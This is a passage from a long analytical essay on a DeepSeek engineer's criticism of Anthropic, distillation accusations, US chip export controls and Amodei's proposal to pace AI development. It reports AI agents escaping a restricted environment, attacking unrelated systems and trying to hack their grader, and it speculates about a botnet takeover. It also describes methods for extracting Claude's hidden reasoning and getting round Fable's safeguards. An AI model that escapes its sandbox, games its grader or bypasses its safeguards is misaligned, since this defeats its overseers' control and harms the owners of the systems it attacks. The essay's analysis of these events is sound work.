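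Yuyuan Tantian also claimed a wave of public opposition to Anthropic in the United States, while noting that 47 per cent of American developers used Claude Code. That figure weakens the claim of public opposition, though it supports the case that Anthropic is powerful. The essay appeared two weeks before Liu's. Nothing shows that Liu had read it, but by the time he wrote, official commentary in China had already portrayed Anthropic as seeking hegemony.

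The account linked Anthropic's grand claims about the future to its coming stock market listing, and commercial self-interest is the most natural suspicion. Chip restrictions hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Distillation threatens its income, and a company about to sell shares has every reason to say that cheaper rivals cheated. But Anthropic gave up a good deal of revenue by refusing Chinese-owned customers, and Amodei was calling for stronger controls before R1 made DeepSeek famous. He may well believe what he says about China and also profit from it. The motive is a reason to check Anthropic's evidence carefully, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's staff opened the accounts.

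#### The report of 10 September

A Chinese outlet wrote that an Anthropic report from around the time of Liu's essay had criticised DeepSeek by name. This was very probably the misuse report of 10 September. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) gives that date and singles out DeepSeek among the accused, as does the Indian news site ThePrint. Anthropic now accused seven Chinese labs, and its charge against DeepSeek was far more serious than the one it had made in February.

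According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had been passing its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them. Many programmers use DeepSeek's models through third-party coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. DeepSeek allegedly checked incoming requests for text that revealed such a tool, tagged those users and sent some of their requests to Claude Opus. This would provide excellent training data, because real programmers' problems are hard to invent and each one would come with a stronger model's answer.

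DeepSeek also wanted Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic tries to hide. Claude returns a "signature" instead of the full reasoning, and Anthropic's system uses it to look up the hidden text if the conversation continues. DeepSeek allegedly saved the signature, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. Anthropic says Moonshot used the same method.

Anthropic counted over 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in 14 days of July 2026, or about 860,000 a day. The total was about 80 times the one it had reported in February. The table compares the two reports.

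| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million between May and July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million between May and July |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
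| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The seventh lab, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and Anthropic gave no figure for it. The other labs' totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the labs, and they don't show how much of the data was used in training. Anthropic named three versions of Alibaba's Qwen model that it believed had benefited from distillation. It named no DeepSeek model and did not claim that V4.1 had benefited from Claude.

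If the relaying happened as described, DeepSeek wronged its own users as well as Anthropic. One set of requests contained the organisation and goals of a Chinese technology company's main AI programme. Another contained working passwords for a Russian government database, from an agency linked to the defence ministry. A third came from engineers building a tool for a Chinese city's police that compared people's movements with police records. Anthropic could see this material arrive, so this part of its account is probably accurate. It was less able to know what DeepSeek had told its customers, but thought they were probably unaware of the relaying, and that the technology company was almost certainly unaware. Some of these customers may also be unhappy that Anthropic read their requests closely enough to describe them in public.

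Anthropic argued that the copying was a security risk because a developer who distils Claude gets its abilities without its safeguards. It said its own research had found that dangerous biological or hacking skills could improve even when the copied exchanges contained little on either subject. The argument is plausible, since general reasoning helps with almost any task, but it needs more support than Anthropic gave, which was one sentence about unpublished results, with no figures.

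In the week that DeepSeek released the model Liu had helped to build, Anthropic accused colleagues of his of deceiving their customers. That doesn't make his comparison any fairer, but it helps explain why he picked Anthropic and not OpenAI. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek but had not recently repeated it at such length.

### Export controls in December 2026

In his 2025 article, Amodei wanted the government to ban even the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia was still allowed to sell to China. The government at first loosened the controls instead. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls at the Commerce Department, put this into effect with its *Revision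 to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Officials would now review applications to sell such chips to China case by case, instead of presuming they should be refused.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, restated a 2023 requirement that exporters obtain a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself was located. Anthropic's ownership rule follows much the same logic.

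A Chinese developer such as DeepSeek could still rent chips that it could not legally import, for example by paying a data centre in Malaysia to run its training. In mid-November BIS (2026) announced a rule against such remote access, which took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China.

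The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the commerce secretary considers these countries more likely than most to let chips leak elsewhere. Kratsios believed Moonshot had trained its models in Thailand. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) notes that the rule came in the week of Trump's planned visit to China and that his administration was divided over chip sales.

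Nanos and colleagues cite reports that by early December Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. A large gap remained because, they wrote, a Chinese company could still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

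## Amodei's call to slow AI and Liu's reason for racing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) asked the whole AI industry to slow down. Chip controls were one part of his plan. About a day later, Liu posted his essay, in which he wrote that he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race". Some journalists took the essay as an answer to Amodei, but Liu never mentions him, and the race he describes is mainly about his own job.

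### The case for pacing

Amodei calls his proposal "pacing". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. When people first proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone much or to act coherently in the world. Slowing down to study their faults would have been like learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do show such faults, so researchers could now use extra time well. He thought even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

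Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared the faster progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was a July incident at OpenAI, in which AI agents broke out of a restricted environment and into Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. In Amodei's account, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked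 computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

The incident is good evidence that groups of agents can go badly wrong in ways their developer did not intend. It is much weaker evidence for the timetable of 6 to 12 months, which depends on how fast capabilities grow and which Amodei offers only as a worry.

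The plan has three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. He concedes that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify the other side's compliance.

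Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. This was a real concession, but it concerned access, and any limit on speed would have to wait for the other companies.

### Staying ahead of China

Amodei did not want American companies to slow down so far that Chinese developers could catch up, according to SecurityLab's summary of the essay. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He called for the export controls to continue, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, an Associated Press story (Castillo and Chan, 2026). He thought his measures, if carried out well, would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years.

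On this view, chip controls could let American developers slow down without losing their lead. Suppose, for illustration, that they are six months ahead and slow to three quarters of their normal speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The gap would shrink by a quarter of a month every month and close in two years. If chip controls also held Chinese developers to three quarters of their normal speed, the gap would never close.

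Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American advantage comes more from having about nine times China's computing power for AI than from being a few months ahead in research. As AI improves, that computing power can run more AI researchers and workers, so the United States could slow down for a while and still speed up later. Parrack considers ways this might fail, such as China pooling its chips while American companies keep theirs separate, or the export controls breaking down.

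Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, doubts that any likely lead would be long enough. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. No American lead is that long, so a slowdown would probably need an agreement with China. Lifland was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a follow-up of 30 November that proposes principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary steps by Anthropic. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, whereas Lifland wanted one as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious.

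Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger needs more support than it gets. He accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities count as a lead, how large the lead must be, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. These questions are fair, and they apply equally to anyone who thinks an American company with the best model would dominate the world.

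### How people received the essay

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday morning. Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that by that night Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly backed him. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, Altman agreed and promised evaluators similar access to OpenAI, and Hassabis said the essay pointed in the right direction.

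This was unusual among fierce competitors, though all of them lead companies at or near the front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Embedded evaluators answer part of this objection, as long as the companies can't choose them, direct them or suppress their findings.

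President Trump opposed the idea. On the Sunday he said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang put the call on loudspeaker. According to DoNews, Trump dismissed the talk of danger and slowing down as a hoax, and Huang assured him that it would not happen. Huang had an obvious interest in a faster race, since Nvidia sells the chips it requires. On 15 September the main American index of chip companies fell 5.86 per cent, and Nvidia lost about $177 billion in value. DoNews attributes the fall to the proposal. If that is right, investors thought a slowdown was at least possible.

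Some critics had the opposite worry to Karpf's, which Leavy (2026) summed up in the headline *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Beijing did not welcome the plan. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The day before, an editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times had attacked Amodei.

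A longer Global Times report, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik carried as *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and misquoted one of them. Amodei had called China the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI, but the report left out "autocratic", so he seemed to rank China first in the world.

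Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms commentator, made a better point in the same report. He found it contradictory for Amodei to say that pacing needs China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. The two aims are compatible if the lead is a bargaining chip, but they conflict if China must accept second place whatever it agrees to. Shultz (2026) made much the same complaint from the American side in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, noting that Amodei had just told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China".

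The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. Liu fears something similar, but Amodei does not mention open weights when he lists his three steps.

### Liu's arms race

Liu discusses racing when he explains why he keeps improving the kernels that will hasten his own replacement. In the full text, which Long reprints, he writes that even if he slacked off or deliberately obstructed the training of DeepSeek's models, other companies' models would develop as usual and still finish him off.

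Liu writes that he would rather not be overthrown, but if somebody must overthrow him, he hopes to do it himself. He adds that while everyone else is so intent on destroying themselves, he has to join the arms race too. iFeng summarized this as "if you don't do it, others will".

Liu does not say which companies he means. They could be American, but his argument would apply equally to Moonshot and Alibaba. Here he describes losing work he loves, and does not mention national power or losing control of AI.

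### The race as a game

A small game makes the structure of Liu's argument easier to see. Two developers, DeepSeek and a rival, each choose whether to slow down or race. Each cell below lists DeepSeek's payoff first and the rival's second. The numbers are invented for illustration, and higher is better.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **DeepSeek races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

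DeepSeek does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival races, DeepSeek gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. If the rival slows, DeepSeek gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term DoNews uses for the AI race.

Liu says that the others will race and that he therefore must too, which covers only the right-hand column of the table. He never says what he would want if the others stopped. Since he would rather not be replaced at all, he might well prefer to slow down too. If so, his problem would be that he can't trust anyone else to stop, and he would not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

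If a developer that races alone is quite likely to lose control of its own model, as Amodei fears, its payoff for winning might fall from 4 to 2. Slowing would then be the best reply to a rival that slows, because it yields 3 instead of 2, but racing would still be the best reply to a rival that races. Someone who takes the July incident seriously has less reason to want to win the race, but still has to worry about being the only one to slow down.

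A binding agreement could change the result in the original game by penalizing developers that race. With a 2-point penalty, racing earns 2 points instead of 4 against a rival that slows, and 0 instead of 2 against a rival that races, so slowing is better in both cases. If some violations go undetected, the average penalty for racing still has to exceed 1 point. A 2-point penalty therefore works only if inspectors catch more than half of violations, and a 10-point penalty works if they catch more than a tenth.

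Verification can help even without a penalty. Suppose the payoffs in the first table are monthly and the developers play for a year. Each can promise to slow down until inspectors report that the other is cheating, and then to race. If inspectors take a month to detect cheating, the totals for the year are as follows.

| | Rival keeps the promise | Rival races all year |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek keeps the promise** | 36, 36 | 23, 26 |
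| **DeepSeek races all year** | 26, 23 | 24, 24 |

A developer that cheats gains 4 in the first month but only 2 in each of the other eleven, for a total of 26, while keeping the promise brings 36. So neither developer gains by racing all year if it expects the other to keep its word. If it expects the other to cheat, it does slightly better by racing, which brings 24, than by trying to cooperate, which brings 23. With these numbers, cheating brings more than keeping the promise only if inspectors take more than six months to notice.

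This is the strongest argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators, whom he calls the key step for verifying any commitment. People inside a company would probably notice a secret training run much sooner than people outside it. But the evaluators' task is harder if AI can quickly build better AI, which is Amodei's first reason for pacing. One month's head start could then be worth far more than 4 points. Once it is worth more than 14, cheating is the better choice even if inspectors catch it after a month.

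The game also treats the two developers as equals, which DeepSeek and Anthropic are not. A deal that slows both by the same amount keeps the follower behind. If the follower values permanent second place at 1.5 a month and an open race at 2, it will refuse the deal however good the inspectors are. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) takes this to be China's position and argues that the United States should threaten to throttle Chinese AI development to bring about a mutual deal. In the game, such a threat could cut the follower's payoff for racing from 2 to 1, so that it would prefer a deal worth 1.5. But China has no reason to sign if the United States will keep the controls either way.

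### Would it matter if Liu stopped?

Liu's premise that others would replace him anyway is probably right about the timing, which depends on when the first company builds a model that writes kernels as well as he does. Suppose three companies would build such a model in January, April and July 2027, with DeepSeek's due in April. If his departure delayed DeepSeek by three months, the first model would still arrive in January. His skills would lose much of their value then, provided other companies could use that model or a close copy.

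There is good evidence that the others are not waiting for him. In *DeepSeek的“算子仙人”决定和自己的手艺说再见*, a newspaper report from Hangzhou, Zheng 郑 (2026) cites Google's chief executive as saying in April that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 25 per cent in October 2024. Google's engineers review that code, but Liu's employer has no influence over whether they use AI to write it.

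The premise is weaker if Liu is exceptionally good. DeepSeek publishes kernels that other developers can use, so his best ideas may speed up other companies too. He is also proud of beating the chipmaker's own kernels, which suggests he is hard to replace for now. If DeepSeek couldn't find anyone as good, his departure would slow it down, and perhaps slow others a little, but it probably wouldn't delay a capable kernel-writing AI for long.

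Liu's reasoning may be correct for one engineer, but it doesn't follow that engineers as a group have no choice. If each departure delayed DeepSeek's next model by one day, each of the roughly 465 people on V4.1's staff list could truthfully say that leaving would make hardly any difference. But if they all left, there would be no next model. The same applies to companies, each of which can say that the race would go on without it.

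It also doesn't show that he ought to race. If his choice doesn't affect when AI overtakes him, the timing gives him no more reason to continue than to stop. His reason to continue must be something he gets from the work, such as pleasure, pride or pay. Liu is fairly open about such motives. Zheng reports that Liu turned down doctoral places at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon for six reasons, with money listed first.

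Liu does think his work can affect who controls AI. At the end of the essay, he hopes that DeepSeek's open models will pull the world back a little from rule by a few technology companies. He could believe, without contradiction, that nobody can stop AI from writing kernels but that people can still influence who controls it. But then he can't claim that his own part in DeepSeek's success makes no difference.

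Amodei defends Anthropic's work with much the same argument as Liu, but he also asks what could make everyone slow down together. Liu doesn't discuss a collective slowdown, perhaps because an engineer can do little to bring one about.

### Was the remark a reply to Amodei?

The timing makes the idea plausible. Long's copy of Liu's essay is timestamped 00:26 on 14 September, around midday on the 13th in the eastern United States. By then, Amodei's essay had been out for roughly a day, and Global Times had already attacked it. An AI engineer in Hangzhou had probably heard of it, though there is no proof that Liu had read it.

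Liu's choice of target fits too. Amodei had just said that America should stay ahead, and Liu singled out Amodei's company as the one that should not have the most advanced AI. But Anthropic's 10 September accusations against DeepSeek would explain the choice equally well. If Liu meant to attack the agreement between the leading companies, he left out most of its members. He did not compare OpenAI to Hitler, for example, although Altman had also endorsed pacing by then.

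Two outlets stated the connection as if Liu had made it himself. SecurityLab wrote that he had sharply opposed the idea of slowing down. The technology outlet Zimubang, in the column that DoNews carried, wrote that he had hit back hard at the "slowdown consensus" of Amodei and Altman. Zimubang also wrote that slowing down protects the leaders and is suicide for those chasing them, a line that does not appear in Liu's essay. The connection is a natural one to draw, but neither outlet quotes Liu on Amodei's plan, so their accounts add no evidence about what he intended.

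The essay never names Amodei or mentions pacing, evaluators, an agreement between companies or chip controls. Its only remark about delaying a model is about Liu obstructing DeepSeek's own training. It opens with the release of V4.1, which was enough to prompt Liu to reflect on his work. The arms-race paragraph comes early, where he discusses his job, and the remark about Anthropic comes near the end, where he discusses who gets to use AI. Zimubang combined the two into one argument against slowing down.

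In his follow-up note of 15 September, Liu denied that he had meant to stress how unlikeable Anthropic is. The denial isn't conclusive, because he had reason to play down a sentence that had caused trouble, but it is consistent with most of the essay. The essay as a whole was very probably not a reply to Amodei, though Liu may have had Amodei's words, which were in the news that weekend, in mind when he chose Anthropic for the comparison.

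## Would one company's control of the most advanced AI be catastrophic?

Liu's claim about power can be judged separately from whether he had Amodei in mind. He gives little argument for it beyond a sketch of two ways society could go. Permanent control of the most advanced AI by any one company would probably be a catastrophe, but Anthropic's lead in 2026 was far from permanent control.

### Liu's two futures

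In Zhang's translation, Liu writes that AI may push society towards one of two extremes. In the first, which he calls communism, production rises so much that people live far better than they do now. Official Chinese doctrine treats communism as a future stage of history with plenty for everybody, so he doesn't mean the country's present system.

In the second, a few technology companies control most resources. A tiny minority use the best AI and approach what Liu calls "machine ascension", while everyone else makes do with feeble AI. 박 reports that Liu also expected it to become harder to move between social classes. DoNews explains the reference to *Cyberpunk 2077*, a game in which giant corporations such as Arasaka hold the power that governments once had, keep their own armies and run the city. The rich have the best technology, and most residents live in squalor with shoddy artificial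 body parts.

The two futures differ mainly in who gets the technology. Liu calls them extremes, so a future between them is possible, such as one roughly like the present, in which a few companies own the best AI and sell it to nearly anyone who pays. He doesn't explain how the abundance in his first future would reach everyone. Cheap AI would help, but people would still need land, energy and some say in how they are governed.

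His second future combines exclusion, where most people can't use the best AI, with domination, where those who can use it rule the rest. Exclusion alone might be unjust but not catastrophic. If the feeble AI of 2035 is much better than the best AI of 2026, people stuck with it could still be better off than anyone is today. Only domination could be nearly as grave as Hitler with an atomic bomb, so defending Liu's remark requires an argument about domination.

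### What the remark has to assume

That argument has four premises:

1. The most advanced AI gives its holder decisive power over everyone else.
2. The holder's lead lasts.
3. Anthropic, as the holder, would keep the AI from most people.
4. No outside body could correct this.

The answer depends largely on what "control" means. A company has a *temporary lead* if its model is the best but others are close behind and may overtake it. It has a *monopoly* if, for a time, nobody else has a comparable model. It has *permanent control* if no competitor, government or public can end the monopoly.

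Liu's remark makes sense only if he feared permanent control, which fits the word "forever" in the question he put to his readers just before it. He can't have feared a temporary lead, because Anthropic already shared first place when he wrote. A monopoly could do a lot of damage, since the company could charge what it liked and decide which industries and countries got ahead. But people could undo much of the harm once others caught up, unless the company used its monopoly to stop anyone from ever doing so, which would make its control permanent.

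Liu doesn't estimate how likely permanent control is. Someone could agree with him about how serious it would be and still think it improbable. Suppose a reader gives the first premise a 50 per cent chance, and the others 20, 50 and 30 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then 1.5 per cent. A risk of that size would justify a great deal of effort to prevent permanent control, but it wouldn't make Anthropic's next release a disaster.

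### Decisive power

The best argument for the first premise starts from the fact that nobody has ever seized a country alone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and many others, any of whom can refuse. Advanced AI could do their work. The danger grows if the AI systems are loyal to one leader, if their developer has hidden such a loyalty in systems that others rely on, or if a few people have exclusive access to the strongest capabilities, which is Liu's worry.

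Anthropic has acknowledged this risk itself. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei included AI companies among the groups that might use AI to seize power, although the Chinese Communist Party worried him more. In its constitution for Claude, a document on how the model should think and behave, Anthropic counts an illegitimate seizure of power by a group of people among the worst possible outcomes, and names itself as a group that might attempt one. It tells Claude to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. But Anthropic also trains Claude, so it could train the refusal out.

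The models of December 2026 don't give anyone power of this kind. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects an AI completes well enough for a client to accept. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. A dictator who relied on it would still need a lot of people. But Fable 5.1, released only about two months earlier, scored 17.9 per cent.

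Sole possession of an AI model would matter most today in hacking. Anthropic said in April that its new model, Mythos, could find and exploit flaws in software. A company with the only such model could break into many systems before their owners fixed the flaws. That would be a serious weapon, though it wouldn't by itself defeat an army or feed a population. One company's control would plausibly be catastrophic if its AI could do any intellectual task, but this is much less plausible for any AI that existed when Liu wrote.

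### How long a lead lasts

Part of the answer depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, which researchers can measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a general index and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. The research group Epoch AI has made similar comparisons, including Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which covers cybersecurity. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, separated public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

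| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo), 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average over early 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
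| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The 93-day gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since because no better open model has appeared. It may also understate how far behind open models are, because developers can tune a model for tests they have seen. The larger gap on private benchmarks is probably closer to the truth. Even so, the longest gap in the table is ten months. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the closed ones keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks. Open models lose a lot of business by always being a few months behind, but they still compete with closed ones.

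Anthropic's lead was shorter than any of these gaps, because its closest competitors also sell closed models. In October, its Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top of Epoch AI's index with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 23 October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the Chinese model had scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, both on 53. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had led that index 39 days earlier, when Liu published his essay. Fable 5.2 has since put Anthropic in front again, though Anthropic's own results show one of Google's models ahead on a test of business tasks.

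One company's lead can also provoke rivals into catching up. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, was its only source of funding until 2026, when it raised $7.4 billion from outside investors. The Information, citing three people familiar with Liang's thinking, reports that Mythos changed his mind about taking outside money.

There are two reasons to think the lead could become longer or more valuable. First, the measurements cover only models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company finishes a model two months before releasing it, and an open model matches it three months after the release, the company has been ahead for five months. Open-weight developers have unreleased models too, which offsets some of this extra lead.

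AI that does AI research is the more important reason. Suppose an open-weight developer is three months behind a leading lab, and the lab builds an AI that doubles the speed of its research. The follower builds an equally good AI three months later. In those three months, the leader makes six months' progress at the old pace while the follower makes three. The follower is still three months behind on the calendar, but the difference in ability has doubled. If research ran ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace, so a lead that looks harmless now might become decisive.

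The calculation assumes that the follower gets no help and has enough chips. In practice, followers can shorten the gap by copying published methods, hiring staff and training on the leader's outputs. Chinese followers are at a disadvantage in chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. But several American companies share that 72 per cent. If AI-run research did produce a runaway lead, a handful of American companies would be more likely to hold it than Anthropic alone. That outcome is closer to Liu's second future, which involves a few technology companies, than to his remark about a single company.

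### Who gets Mythos

Anthropic has already had to decide whether to share a model it considered dangerous. When it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it was not making the model generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities. It gave selected organisations access to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. It later extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

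The software developer Willison wrote at the time that the security risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. He also quoted Anthropic's promise to release models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. In late May the company said it would do so within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Most customers had waited about two months by the time it released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a release that Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

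Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or weaken its answers on subjects such as hacking and dangerous biology. The difference is small on other subjects. For example, Fable scores 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific research and Mythos scores 75.3. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos, and Anthropic decides which of them qualify.

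This is fairly good evidence against the premise that Anthropic would keep its best AI from most people, because it sold such a model despite having a respectable reason to keep it. It also has a strong financial motive to sell, particularly before a stock market listing. But if an AI became so capable that a company earned more by using it to run its own businesses and research than by renting it out, the company would have a financial motive to keep it for itself.

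Liu could also reply that the arrangement resembles the future he fears. 网易's *DeepSeek算子负责人长文引爆网络，《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》是在反击Anthropic吗* (2026), an article by Guancha, describes that future as one where ordinary people get restricted tools and only the rich and powerful get unrestricted AI. Anthropic does sell a restricted version to the public and reserve a fuller one for chosen users, but it chooses them for their work in security or biology, and the restrictions affect only a few subjects. Liu's complaint is much stronger on behalf of people in China, because Anthropic sells them nothing and he writes that the best AI should go to everyone, which presumably includes them.

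### Who could overrule Anthropic

The American government showed twice in 2026 that it could. Yao and Li (2026) recount the first case in *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation*. Claude had been running on classified military networks since 2025. Anthropic told the Pentagon it could not accept Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or for choosing targets to attack without human involvement. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to lift all such restrictions and allow Claude's use for "all lawful purposes".

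Hegseth threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from much government business, or to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to requisition Claude and have it modified. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too risky to use and the second that it was too important to do without. Anthropic didn't give in, and about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

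The Pentagon went ahead with the designation, and Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is a version of Liu's complaint that a private company should not have the last word over such a powerful system, but the government wanted that power for the state.

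The second case was quicker. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a US government letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. To be sure of complying, it switched both models off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details. The company believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said other public models could do the same.

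A senior administration official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. DW reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had made commitments about finding and dealing with security problems. It was unclear what the company had changed, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

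Customers can put pressure on the company too. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days to check for misuse. Guancha, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia and Palantir restricted their use of Claude over this. It also reports that the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman uses only open models for its core research and programming, and runs them on machines with no outside connection. Anthropic now plans a system that would run the safety checks on data stored by the customer. Customers have this influence because they can switch to other developers' models, and they would lose it under a monopoly.

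So the fourth premise is false of Anthropic today. Arasaka has an army, whereas one letter from the government was enough to make Anthropic withdraw its best models. But Anthropic depended on courts, contracts and customers. A company whose AI gave it decisive power might not, so governments would have to act before it got that far. They would have some warning, because training such a system takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide.

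Washington's use of its power would do little to reassure Liu. The government wanted fewer limits on military use and, for over two weeks, no foreign users, and neither demand would have given more people access to the best AI.

### Would another holder be safer?

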